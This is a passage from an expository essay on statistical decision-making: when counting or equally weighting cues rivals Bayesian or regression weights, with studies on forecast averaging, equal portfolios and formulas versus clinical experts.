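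Counting two positive tests to none at least moves the estimate in the right direction, whereas averaging lowers the probability from 70 per cent to 45 after a second positive result. But someone who scored each test by whether its percentage was above 50 would get a tie, because test B's 20 per cent would look like evidence against the trait. In fact the positive result on test B makes the trait 20 times as probable as it was before. An item counts in favour of the trait only if its percentage is above the base rate, so even counting requires a rough idea of the base rate. In another version of the question, the base rate was 20 per cent, so test B carried no information and the correct answer was 70 per cent, yet a sixth of the students gave a higher answer.

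Averaging can also stop a whole population from learning. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that each newcomer gets a private signal about some fact, asks one other person's opinion, and averages the two. If the signals are right two-thirds of the time, opinions settle with a third of the population leaning towards the wrong answer. If everyone applied Bayes' rule instead, a population in which everybody knows the truth would be stable.

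### Why counting cannot win on average

When cues are independent, their accuracies are known and the prior odds are even, no decision rule is more accurate than weighting each cue by its log-odds of being correct. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* and attribute the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). For any pattern of cues, either those pointing to yes are correct and the rest are mistaken, or the reverse. The log-odds sum always picks the more probable case, so a rule that chooses differently on any pattern can at best tie.

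The argument also holds for unequal priors and dependent evidence, provided that the person uses the correct probability of each whole pattern. Because the result is about averages, a count can still be right in a particular case where Bayes' rule is wrong. With the five original cues, this happens in 3.1 per cent of cases, and the reverse happens in 4.5 per cent. But if counting predicts better than someone's Bayesian calculation over a long run of cases, the calculation must have used wrong numbers. If the prior was right, the person must not have known the likelihood ratios, including how they change when one item depends on another.

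## Counting evidence when its strength is uncertain

People usually have to estimate likelihood ratios from a limited record. A doctor may know that a sign pointed to the right diagnosis in nine of the last ten cases, but not how often it does so in the long run. The doctor can put odds of 9 to 1 directly into Bayes' rule, or first combine the record with a prior belief about how accurate such signs tend to be.

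Counting cues can be considerably more accurate than weighting them by their past records. Suppose that three independent cues are each right 70 per cent of the time, and that yes and no start out equally likely. Nobody knows the three accuracies, but over ten past cases the cues were right nine, seven and six times. Someone who takes these records at face value will give the cues odds of 9, 2.33 and 1.5. The last two multiply to only 3.5, so the first cue outweighs the other two together. Anyone using these odds therefore always follows the first cue and is right 70 per cent of the time, whereas a majority vote is right 78 per cent.

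Records like these are common. With ten cases per cue, odds taken at face value give the same verdicts as the majority only about 31 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, they are nearly always no more accurate than a single cue, and their average accuracy is below 73 per cent.

Now suppose someone starts with a prior worth 20 cases, as if each cue had already been right 14 times and wrong six times. Adding the real records gives 23 to 7, 21 to 9 and 20 to 10, or odds of about 3.3, 2.3 and 2. Any two cues outweigh the third, so Bayes' rule gives the majority's verdict. With this prior, it matches the majority for about 95 per cent of possible records, and its average accuracy is about 78 per cent.

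That prior works well partly because it is centred on the true accuracy. A flat prior, on which every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, adds only one success and one failure to each record. The odds become 5, 2 and 1.4, and the first cue still outweighs the other two combined. So a person who applies Bayes' rule correctly with a prior can still do worse than someone who counts.

Uncertainty also weakens evidence that might be very strong. If a cue is right either 99 or 51 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely, its chance of being right is 75 per cent, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Averaging the two possible likelihood ratios, 99 and 1.04, would give 50, which is far too high.

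Dawes compared equal weights with regression without a prior, which takes its estimated weights at face value. By analogy, his results count against treating estimated likelihood ratios as exact, but not against combining those estimates with a sensible prior over the ratios.

### A prior over the weights

Equal weights are themselves a Bayesian answer under one particular prior. Suppose that the cues are standardised and uncorrelated, and that a person expects every weight to lie near a common value m. The person's prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t. Regression on n cases then gives a cue the fitted weight b, with a sampling variance of s²/n, where s² is again the noise variance. Bayes' rule combines the two:

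estimated weight = m + c × (b − m), where c = t² / (t² + s²/n)

If t is zero, c is zero and every cue gets the weight m. If t is very large, c is close to 1 and the estimates are close to the least-squares weights. For values of t in between, each weight lies between m and its fitted value. This is the mixture of equal and fitted weights described earlier, with a break-even point of s²/t² cases.

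The data can help to choose t. Fitted weights differ from one another partly because the true weights differ and partly because of sampling error, so their variance should be about t² + s²/n. Subtracting s²/n leaves an estimate of t², which counts as zero if the result is negative. The table applies this to five fitted weights whose mean is .24 and whose variance is .0132, with a noise variance of .70:

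| Cases | Estimate of t | c | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | – | – | .10 | .18 | .22 | .30 | .40 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | .24 | .24 | .24 | .24 | .24 |
| 100 | .08 | .47 | .17 | .21 | .23 | .27 | .32 |
| 1,000 | .11 | .95 | .11 | .18 | .22 | .30 | .39 |

With 40 cases, sampling error alone could produce all the differences between the fitted weights, so the method returns equal weights. With 1,000 cases, it returns almost exactly the regression weights. But five weights are too few to estimate t precisely, so treating the estimate as exact repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. A fuller analysis would also put a prior on t.

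If there are no past outcomes, c is zero whatever t is, so someone who thinks the weights may differ greatly but has no idea which are larger should still use equal weights. Dawes's admissions committee is in this position because it can't measure "professional self-actualization". Only someone who keeps equal weights however many outcomes come in has to believe that the weights really are equal.

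The argument assumes that the person has no reason to rank the cues. A detective who knows that fingerprints are far more reliable than rumours should give the two kinds of evidence different values of m, even without a record of past cases.

### Tallying as an extreme prior

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reach equal weights in a different way in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They consider choices between two options, such as which of two houses sold for more. Each cue favours one house, the other or neither. *Tallying*, the psychologists' term for counting, picks the house with more cues in its favour.

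Their prior for each weight is half of a bell curve centred on zero, because it assumes that the modeller knows the direction of every cue and so excludes weights with the wrong sign. If the full curve has a standard deviation of t, the average of the half is about .80 × t. As t shrinks, the data lose their influence and every estimated weight approaches this average. The weights all approach zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios affect which house wins, so the method becomes tallying in the limit.

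This result depends on knowing the sign of each cue's weight. If the prior is instead centred on zero and allows both signs, the weights of standardised cues become proportional to their separate correlations with the outcome as t shrinks. The limit is then the correlation weights that Dana and Dawes tested, not equal weights.

Parpart and colleagues tested their models on 20 data sets that other researchers had used to compare simple rules with regression. The subjects included house prices, the sleep of mammals and the attractiveness of famous people. Each set had 3 to 18 cues and 11 to 395 objects. Parpart and colleagues recorded each measurement only as above or below the median, and paired every object with every other. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 pairs, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits.

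A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20 data sets, whatever the number of training pairs. Tallying also did worse than regression when both had the correct signs, even with only ten training pairs. In a second set of simulations, the models had to learn the signs from the training pairs. Tallying then did better than ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 data sets when the models were trained on 10 or 20 pairs, though an intermediate prior was again best in all 20. Parpart and colleagues conclude that regression does worse than tallying in small samples because it gets signs wrong, which was also Newman's explanation.

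The score of 20 out of 20 is less impressive than it sounds, because Parpart and colleagues tried 21 strengths of prior and compared their accuracy on the test pairs. Nineteen of the 21 were intermediate, so one of them was likely to do best. Someone with only ten training pairs would have to choose a strength without seeing the test results, and might choose badly. In the first simulations, the signs also came from the full data set, so every model used the correct directions. The results show that some intermediate prior can improve on both extremes, but not that a person with very little data would find it.

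A prior centred on zero is also odd for cues that someone has chosen because they seem relevant. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, give the example of a new home, whose quality nobody would expect to be unrelated to the builders' experience. They therefore pull the weights towards tallying instead, by choosing the weights that minimise

squared prediction error + θ × squared distance from the tallying weights

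Each cue's sign is learned from the training data, and then a single size is fitted for all the tallying weights. A θ of zero gives ordinary regression, and a very large θ gives tallying. De Rooij and colleagues use a very similar method that pulls weights towards one another.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues trained this model on 50 pairs from each of the same 20 data sets. It predicted reasonably well at every value of θ, because even the largest values only turned it into a tally. Ridge regression also did well overall, but it got worse at high values as its weights approached zero. Pulling the weights towards a shuffled set of regression weights did not give the protection that the tally did, so the target has to be sensible. The results were similar when the models used nine cell features to predict which of 478 breast tumours were malignant.

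The main benefit is protection against a badly chosen θ. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues grant that such extreme values may not often arise in ridge regression in practice. They also note that their method uses the training data twice, once to set the target and once to fit the weights, which could bias the results or make the model overconfident.

### Adding noisy probabilities

Peter Juslin, Håkan Nilsson and Anders Winman made a related case for simple addition in *Probability Theory: Not the Very Guide of Life* (2009). Probability theory often requires multiplication, for example to find the chance that two independent events both happen, but people tend to take a weighted average instead. In the paper's simulations, when the probabilities came from noisy sources such as small samples, combining them linearly was often about as accurate as following probability theory. In *Controlled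 information integration and bayesian inference* (2015), Juslin suggests that this may be why people evolved with so little feeling for multiplying probabilities.

*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports that, in the simulations for two events that both have to happen, a weighted average correlated most highly with the true probabilities when the smaller probability had a weight of .80. This held at every noise level. But correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall. A weighted average always lies between the two probabilities, whereas the chance that both events happen can't be higher than the smaller one. The average may therefore put pairs of events in nearly the right order while overestimating almost all of them.

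A simple calculation shows why noise can favour addition. Take two independent events whose probabilities could each be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. Someone observes a few trials of each event and estimates the chance that both happen. The best linear rule for the true probabilities is to add them, halve the sum and subtract ¼. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of multiplying and of this rule, first with the observed proportions and then after adding one success and one failure to each record, as the flat prior requires:

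| Trials of each event | Multiply proportions | Add proportions | Multiply, with prior | Add, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .200 | .186 | .145 | .154 |
| 10 | .107 | .124 | .095 | .118 |
| 100 | .033 | .088 | .033 | .088 |

With the raw proportions, addition is more accurate for samples of up to four trials. Multiplication magnifies the errors in small samples, while addition introduces an error that stays the same as data accumulate. With the flat prior, multiplication is more accurate at every sample size. This example is the best case for the flat prior, because the prior is exactly right here. Even so, addition's advantage in this example comes entirely from using noisy proportions without correcting them.

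The 2009 simulations support counting evidence only indirectly, because adding probabilities is not the same as counting evidence. They show that a linear rule can stand in for a multiplicative one, as a sum of features did in Dawes's ellipse data. Experience does not seem to stop people from averaging probabilities. Juslin describes studies of football bettors who had bet regularly for at least ten years. They translated odds into probabilities very accurately, but when a likely result was added to an unlikely one, they judged the combination more probable than the unlikely one alone and were willing to pay more for the bet.

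If people find addition natural, expressing a problem in log-odds should help them. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues tested this in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats* (2011), with 30 students and 18 problems about medical tests. Each student solved every problem in three formats: probabilities, odds and logarithms of odds. In one problem, 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a positive result is three times as likely for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. In logarithms to base 10, the student only had to add .48 to −2. The answer, −1.52, corresponds to a probability of about 3 per cent.

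Half the students received only an explanation of each scale. Their median answer across the problems was 70 per cent with probabilities and 47 per cent with log-odds. The correct median was about 40 per cent, and ignoring the base rate would have given about 75. The other half also learned how to apply Bayes' rule in each format, though nobody could use pencil and paper. Their median performance matched Bayes' rule exactly with log-odds but was still poor with probabilities.

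The log-odds format also had the advantage of supplying the likelihood ratio ready-made, which left two numbers to combine instead of the three in the probability format. The ordinary odds format supplied the ratio too, but required multiplication. Among students who had learned only the scales, 21 per cent of answers were exactly correct with log-odds, 20 per cent with odds and 1 per cent with probabilities. Their average error was still smaller with log-odds than with odds, so addition does seem to have helped. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) later found much the same in three more experiments. People's additive shortcuts were "surprisingly accurate", but people combined probabilities correctly and consistently only when the problem called for addition.

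These experiments show that people can add weights of evidence they are given, but not that they can estimate the weights themselves, which is the harder task in most real arguments.

### A theorem about when to stop

In *Free Energy Heuristics* (June 2026), Bogdan derived counting from another kind of uncertainty. In the model, a reasoner examines cues one at a time without knowing the precision, a single number that scales the reliability of all the cues and of the reasoner's prior. Bogdan proves that if the precision is uncertain enough, the reasoner should stop after a limited number of cues. In one set of simulations with 30 cues, the best stopping point fell from 30 cues to five as the variance of the precision rose from .05 to 2.

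If all the cues are equally accurate, the reasoner counts the ones examined so far and follows the majority. If each cue's log-odds weight exceeds the sum of all the weaker ones, the reasoner follows the strongest cue. Both rules already follow from the ordinary log-odds sum, and the new theorem adds only the early stop.

When the reasoner stops depends on what it is trying to minimise. Bogdan uses *expected free energy*, a quantity from active inference, a theory of the brain. His version includes a penalty for every change in the reasoner's beliefs about its own reliability. Each new cue adds to the expected penalty but provides less information about the question than the last, so eventually the added penalty outweighs the information gained.

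No such penalty applies to a reasoner who only wants to be right. Bogdan acknowledges that using expected utility instead "would dissolve" the result. This agrees with Good's argument that free evidence helps on average if a person weighs it correctly. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that ignoring cues improves accuracy. Even under the theorem's assumptions, stopping after exactly one cue was the best policy in only 40 of the 1,875 combinations of settings Bogdan tried in the simpler yes-or-no version of the model.

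Bogdan also ran a preregistered test, with the prediction and method of analysis fixed in advance. The test varied how long seven AI language models reasoned before answering 45 questions. For 31 of the questions, such as forecasts with no good precedent, the only answer scored as correct was "cannot be determined". The other 14 had definite answers. On the 31 questions, accuracy fell from 77 per cent without written reasoning to 62 per cent with unlimited reasoning. Using a statistical model, Bogdan estimated that reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 17.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.7 to 25.5. Accuracy on the other 14 questions hardly changed.

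The result met the preregistered standard, but it varied widely between models. The loss was clear in three models from the Qwen2.5 family and uncertain in the two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. One small model improved with reasoning. When Bogdan allowed the effect to differ between questions, the probability that reasoning hurt more on the unanswerable questions fell to 93.5 per cent, below the required 95.

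This is evidence that longer reasoning can make a language model less likely to say that an unanswerable question has no answer. It is only very indirect evidence about counting, because a step of written reasoning isn't a cue with a known direction, and the test did not compare equal weights with unequal ones.

### Rival or approximation

Some psychologists treat counting as a rival to more elaborate reasoning. Gigerenzer and Brighton argued in 2009, in a passage quoted by Parpart and colleagues, that where simple rules do better, "minds would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if those strategies took no extra effort. The 11 data sets in which tallying did better than ordinary regression fit this view. But comparing tallying with ordinary regression means comparing it with a Bayesian who has a poor prior, because regression corresponds to a nearly flat prior over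 the weights, and few people would hold such a prior about cues they had chosen for their relevance.

Parpart and colleagues see counting as an approximation to Bayesian inference. This view explains more of the evidence, including why intermediate priors can do better than both extremes and why the advantage of counting tends to disappear in large samples. Such explanations are also rather easy to construct, because a sufficiently extreme prior can reproduce many simple rules. Finding a prior that matches a rule doesn't show that the prior is reasonable, or that the people who use the rule believe it.

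Counting can also be more accurate than the Bayesian calculation it approximates. In the example of the three cues, counting was right 78 per cent of the time, while Bayes' rule with a flat prior followed the cue with the luckiest record. A good prior would have prevented this, but choosing one requires knowing how accurate such cues usually are. Someone who lacks both that knowledge and a long record loses little by counting, as long as the cues point the right way and don't repeat one another. As the record grows, though, someone who keeps counting is acting as if no evidence could change their belief that the cues are equally strong.

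## Equal and fitted weights compared on real data

How much data fitted weights need before they predict better than equal weights depends on how unequal the best weights are, which the designer of a simulation chooses. Researchers who use real data don't set the true weights, but they still choose the data sets and the cues.

### Tallying against regression

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran the best-known comparison in 1999, on 20 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and sociology. Each method predicted which of two objects scores higher on the criterion, for instance which of two cities has the higher rate of homelessness. The researchers fitted the methods to half of the objects, tested them on pairs from the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times.

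Two of the competitors decide each case on a single cue. *Take-the-best* ranks the cues by how often each one picks the right object, goes through them in that order, and follows the first cue on which the two objects differ. *Minimalist* does the same in random order. Another competitor, *naive Bayes*, weights each cue by its estimated odds of being right and treats the cues as independent. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, give the percentages of correct answers on the test pairs:

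| Method | Cues recoded as high or low | Cues as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 65 | – |
| Multiple regression | 68 | 76 |
| Tallying | 69 | – |
| Take-the-best | 71 | 76 |
| Naive Bayes | 73 | – |

Tallying did slightly better than regression when both used the recoded cues. But recoding throws away most of the detail in a measurement, and regression gained eight points when it used the original numbers. The contest has no figure for tallying with the original numbers, as Hogarth and Karelaia (2004) point out in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*. So the result doesn't show that tallying matches regression with full information.

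The naive Bayes score is more relevant to counting evidence. Naive Bayes and tallying used the same high-or-low cues, and naive Bayes did four points better. Estimating the strength of each cue from half of each data set improved the results, even though naive Bayes ignored the overlap between cues.

That changes when there is very little training data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison on 19 of the data sets with only two to ten training objects. With two, tallying was the most accurate method by a small margin, and naive Bayes scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing. A cue seen only once or twice has usually been right either every time or never, so naive Bayes multiplies by zero for both objects being compared and has to guess. Adding one success and one failure to each cue's record, as a flat prior requires, raised its accuracy to 58 per cent.

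With three to ten training objects, take-the-best did best when it used the cues as measured. It reached 74 per cent with seven objects, close to the 76 per cent it got with half the data. Regression on the same measurements did not overtake tallying until there were nine.

How well take-the-best ranked the cues mattered little for its accuracy. Across repetitions, the correlation between the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the predictions never rose above .2. With two training objects, the correlation between accuracy and the number of cues whose *direction* the method had right was between .6 and .7. The method got a cue's direction right about 60 per cent of the time with two training objects and 80 per cent of the time with ten.

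This supports Dawes's view that the signs matter more than the weights. He also believed that people know the signs, and Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested that by asking people about 51 cues from ten of the data sets. In most of the ten, take-the-best did about as well with people's pooled answers as it would be expected to after learning from half of the objects. However, the researchers left out obscure topics, such as the effect of cloud seeding on rainfall, so the test favoured topics people have sensible intuitions about.

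### Larger contests

Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, ran a similar contest on 63 data sets with between 13 and 601 objects each. They let tallying compare the objects on the original measurements, which fills the gap left in 1999. When the methods learned from half of the objects, tallying came last:

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7 |
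| Decision tree | 74.6 |
| Take-the-best | 74.3 |
| Best single cue | 73.4 |
| Tallying | 72.5 |

Tallying generally ranked first when there were only a few training pairs. The same 63 data sets can therefore support either equal or fitted weights, depending on how many cases the methods learn from.

Tallying does well with little training data because it learns only the direction of each cue, which takes few examples. Suppose a cue points to the right object in 70 per cent of pairs. After one training pair, there is a 70 per cent chance of having its direction right, so the cue will be right on a new pair with probability .7 × .7 + .3 × .3, or 58 per cent. This rises to 61 per cent after three pairs and 67 per cent after 11. Şimşek and Buckmann show that one pair is enough to bring any cue to at least 83 per cent of its maximum accuracy. Further pairs add less and less.

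"Ten training cases" can mean different things in these studies. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared every training object with every other, so ten objects gave 45 pairs. Şimşek and Buckmann used each object only once, so ten pairs required 20 objects. The two studies' break-even points are therefore not comparable.

In a third and harder test, Lichtenberg and Şimşek's *Simple Regression Models* (2017) compared equal weights and other simple models with state-of-the-art regression methods on 60 data sets. The simple models routinely predicted better, especially from small training sets. No simple model did well on all the data sets, but on nearly every data set at least one of them did well. This last finding is of limited help to a forecaster, who has to choose a model before seeing which one works.

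Equal weights are a natural choice for election forecasting because there are so few elections to learn from. In *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, Graefe replaced the regression weights in nine published models of US presidential elections with equal ones. Across the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, the equally weighted versions had the smaller error for six of the nine models, and the average error was 5 per cent lower. This is modest evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, equal weights would still do better in six or more of nine independent comparisons about a quarter of the time. These comparisons were also not independent, since all nine models predicted the same ten elections.

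These contests also overlap. Most of the 63 data sets came from two earlier collections, one of them the 1999 contest, and Parpart and colleagues used the 1999 collection again. Many data sets came from textbooks and software packages, where somebody has usually already removed the irrelevant variables. That helps equal weights, which suffer most from useless cues. The average over these 63 convenient data sets is a reasonable guide to similar ones, but a weaker guide for a hospital or bank whose cues nobody has screened.

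### When one cue beats the sum

It may seem odd that the best single cue beat a tally of all the cues, including that one. Hogarth and Karelaia worked out when this should happen. For k standardised cues with a mean correlation of r with one another, the best cue predicts better than the equally weighted sum if

validity of the best cue / sum of all the validities > 1 / √(k + k(k − 1) × r)

The best cue alone therefore tends to predict better than an equally weighted sum when the validities are very unequal or the cues overlap heavily. For example, if three uncorrelated cues have validities of .60, .30 and .20, their sum has a validity of .64, slightly higher than that of the first cue. If the cues' mean correlation exceeds about .06, the first cue alone predicts better. At a mean correlation of .30, the validity of the sum is .50.

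For normally distributed variables, the share of pairs that a method gets right is ½ + arcsin(validity)/π. A validity of .60 gives 70.5 per cent and one of .50 gives 66.7 per cent. Small gaps in these contests can therefore reflect sizeable differences in validity. Logistic regression's 74.7 per cent and tallying's 72.5 per cent would correspond to validities of about .70 and .65.

The best cue can also do better than regression. At a mean correlation of .30, the best weights for these three cues explain 37.6 per cent of the variance, while the first cue alone explains 36. By the break-even formula for small samples, regression would need nearly 80 cases to make up for estimating two extra weights. This assumes that someone already knows which cue is best. With very few cases it is easy to pick the wrong one, which may be why the single cue did worse than tallying at the start of Şimşek and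 Buckmann's learning curves.

Hogarth and Karelaia describe simulations by Fasolo, McClelland and Todd of choices among 21 options with six attributes each. When the attributes differed in importance, choosing by one attribute captured at least 90 per cent of the total value. When the attributes were negatively correlated, so that options strong on one tended to be weak on another, equal weighting did better with each attribute added.

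### Averages of forecasts

Economists face a similar choice when several models predict the same thing, such as next year's inflation. They can take the plain average of the forecasts, or use the weights that would have given the smallest squared error in the past. The plain average often does better on new data, which economists call the *forecast combination puzzle*. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on combining forecasts back to Bates and Granger (1969) and cites Stock and Watson (2004) for the puzzle.

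It is easy to see why averaging helps at all. For two forecasts,

squared error of the average = average of the squared errors − ¼ × (difference between the forecasts)²

If one model predicts inflation of 2 per cent and another predicts 4, the squared error of their average forecast is exactly 1 lower than the average of their squared errors, whatever inflation turns out to be. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) extends this to forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, and shows that for a large family of scoring rules, the gain from pooling equals a measure of the forecasters' disagreement. Pooling is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the forecasters do on average, so the best forecaster may still do better.

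Sample size largely explains the puzzle, as it does for regression weights on cues. Suppose a forecaster combines 13 forecasts, and the plain average has a squared error 2 per cent higher than the best weights would give. If the weights must add up to 1, the forecaster has to estimate 12 of them, and the fitted weights need about 12/.02 = 600 periods to match the plain average, which is 50 years of monthly data. The best weights would also have to stay the same throughout.

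Even with unlimited data, fitted weights sometimes do no better than equal weights. According to Feng and colleagues, this happens with unbiased forecasts exactly when every forecast's errors have the same covariance with the average of all the forecasts' errors. Forecasts that are equally accurate and equally correlated meet this condition, but so do some others. Suppose that two forecasts have an error variance of 1 and an error covariance of .5 with each other, while a third has a variance of 1.2 and a covariance of .3 with each of them. Each forecast's variance and covariances add up to 1.8, so equal weights are optimal. The third forecast is less accurate, but its lower covariance with the others makes up for this. Krüger gives sufficient conditions that also cover forecasts of whole distributions.

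By the same algebra, equal weights on standardised cues are the best possible in Dawes's problem if each cue's validity is proportional to the sum of its correlations with all the cues, including its correlation of 1 with itself. When the cues are uncorrelated, this condition requires their validities to be equal.

Feng and colleagues tested their condition on forecasts of how much US shares would return above Treasury bills, using 13 economic and financial predictors from 1996 to 2019. They mixed equal and optimised weights in proportions based on past errors. At a horizon of one month, the mixture was mostly equal weights and reduced the squared error by up to 5.4 per cent compared with predicting the historical average, even where equal and optimised weights were each worse than that average on their own. That gain is surprisingly large for a mixture so close to equal weights, and it shrank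 when the researchers extended the data to 2024. At three and six months no method was clearly best, and at one and two years a version of the optimised weights did best.

These results don't carry over directly to unit weights on cues, because each of the 13 forecasts came from a regression on one predictor. If the variables are standardised, each forecast is the predictor's value multiplied by its correlation with the outcome. Averaging the forecasts therefore gives each predictor a weight proportional to that correlation. These are the correlation weights that Dana and Dawes tested beside equal ones, and they have to be estimated from outcomes. Averaging also shrinks the prediction towards the mean. If the 13 predictors were uncorrelated, the best forecast would be the sum of the 13 separate predictions, and the average would be only a thirteenth as far from the mean.

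### Equally divided portfolios

Harford uses the choice of a portfolio to explain Dawes's idea. An investor can split money equally among N assets, which finance calls the 1/N rule. The alternative, which Harry Markowitz devised in 1952, is to estimate each asset's expected return and how the returns move together, then calculate the best trade-off between risk and return. Feng and colleagues report that a 2009 study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal found that equal division often does better than optimised portfolios on data not used in the optimisation.

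Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer’s Rationality for Mortals*, says that Markowitz himself used 1/N, and repeats Gigerenzer's report that the optimised portfolio would have needed 500 years of data to do better. That figure can't apply to every portfolio, because it depends on the number of assets and how much they differ. The optimiser has to estimate 50 expected returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances for 50 assets, but only nine numbers in all for three.

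Optimised weights are also very sensitive to small errors in the estimates. Take two assets whose returns have a correlation of .9 and a standard deviation of 20 per cent each. The portfolio with the least risk puts half the money in each. If the investor wrongly estimates one of the standard deviations as 22 per cent, the calculation puts 96 per cent of the money in the other asset. The true risk rises only from 19.5 to 19.9 per cent, because this is another flat maximum. The losses become serious when there are many assets, or when the investor also has to estimate expected returns, which are much harder to measure than risk.

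The variance of a portfolio's return has the same formula as the error variance of a combined forecast, so Feng and colleagues' condition also identifies when dividing money equally carries the least risk. The parallel with Dawes is looser, because an investor's weights determine the return, while Dawes's weights predict an outcome that doesn't depend on them. Spreading money across assets also reduces risk when the investor knows nothing about them, but adding up cues whose direction is unknown has no comparable benefit.

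### Contests that unequal weights won

An equally weighted average can't subtract part of one forecast to correct the errors of another. Suppose two forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of .8. The best combination gives the first a weight of 1.24 and the second a weight of −.24. When the second forecast is too high, the first probably is too, and subtracting part of the second corrects for that. The best combination has an error variance of .95, compared with 1 for the first forecast alone and 1.41 for the plain average.

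*Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest* (2023) applies this idea to random forests, which normally take a plain average of many decision trees' predictions. Across 14 data sets, allowing some trees to have negative weights generally gave better predictions than requiring all the weights to be positive, in some cases by a wide margin.

Pulling fitted weights towards equality doesn't always work well either. In *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, Vassend (2026) studies how to average the predictions of several statistical models. Like regression weights, weights chosen purely for predictive accuracy can do badly on small data sets, so Vassend pulls them towards starting weights that are lower for models that overfit (fit the old data much better than they predict new data). Pulling the weights towards equality instead gave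 much worse predictions. Equal weights make sense as a starting point if nothing distinguishes the models, but here the modeller could estimate from the same data how much each model overfitted.

People who pool expert opinion also have this kind of information. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows, giving a range and a middle value for each quantity. Each expert's weight depends on how well calibrated their ranges are (a 90 per cent range should contain the true value nine times out of ten) and how narrow those ranges are. In the optimised version, the analyst also drops experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off, chosen to make the pool do best on the test questions.

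Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated two panels of eight experts who answered 20 test questions and then 40 new ones. One panel had four biased or overconfident experts and the other had two. On the new questions, performance weights without a cut-off gave an error 14 to 19 per cent lower than equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, the error ranged from 6 per cent lower than with equal weights to 1 per cent higher. The optimised pools put almost all their weight on one or two experts, so they lost most of the benefit of averaging. The pools without a cut-off spread their weight over the equivalent of three to five experts.

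Calleo built large differences between the experts into the simulation, and a panel of similar experts would gain less. Twenty test questions may also provide less information than twenty independent ones would. In three real panels on political violence, terrorism and oil, many questions were about the same quantity in different regions or years, so one unexpected event could make an expert wrong on several at once. Calleo estimates that each panel's 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as about 11 to 13 independent ones.

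## Experts against formulas

Cooke's method weights experts against one another but doesn't test whether a formula could replace them. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, compare experts with formulas directly. Most of the formulas had fitted weights, so the results mainly support Meehl's claim that formulas predict at least as well as experts. They provide less evidence about Dawes's claim that formulas with equal weights do too.

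William Grove and four colleagues published the largest of the three in 2000. It covers 136 studies in psychology and medicine, which Grove and Meehl had described four years earlier. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the clinicians. By the simplest count, the formula was clearly ahead in nearly half of the studies, about as many were ties, and the clinicians were clearly ahead in eight. Depending on the analysis, the formulas clearly won in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight exceptions to chance and to clinicians having more data than the formula. In practice a tie also favours the formula, because adding up scores costs much less than a clinician's time.

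Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) considered only predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies spanning 56 years, with 92 effect sizes. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest criteria, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate than the practitioners. This is a relative gain, such as 53 correct predictions instead of 47. About half of the 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method, nearly two-fifths were ties, and a tenth favoured the practitioners.

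The third meta-analysis includes more evidence about equal weights. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. The experts always had the information used in the formulas, and often had more. The table gives average validities. The first column for formulas estimates how well they would predict if employers and colleges kept refining the weights with new data. The second estimates how well weights from a single sample would predict new cases.

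| Outcome | Samples | Formula, refined weights | Formula, new cases | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

Kuncel and colleagues conclude that formulas predict job performance more than 50 per cent better than experts do, but the samples they list support an advantage of only about a third. Weighted by sample size, the formulas' nine correlations with job performance average .38, even before any correction for overfitting. The same calculation reproduces the published average of .28 for the experts, and the uncorrected averages for the formulas on the other four outcomes.

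Eight of the 25 samples used unit weights, including both samples on training. The formula predicted better than the experts in all eight, with an average validity of .33 compared with .23. These results are not fully independent, because two studies contributed two outcomes each. They are still the most direct support in the three meta-analyses for the claim that equal weights beat experts. The other 17 samples mostly used fitted weights. Two of them, the Illinois grades and the Oregon faculty ratings, also appear in Dawes's own table.

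### Assessors and random weights

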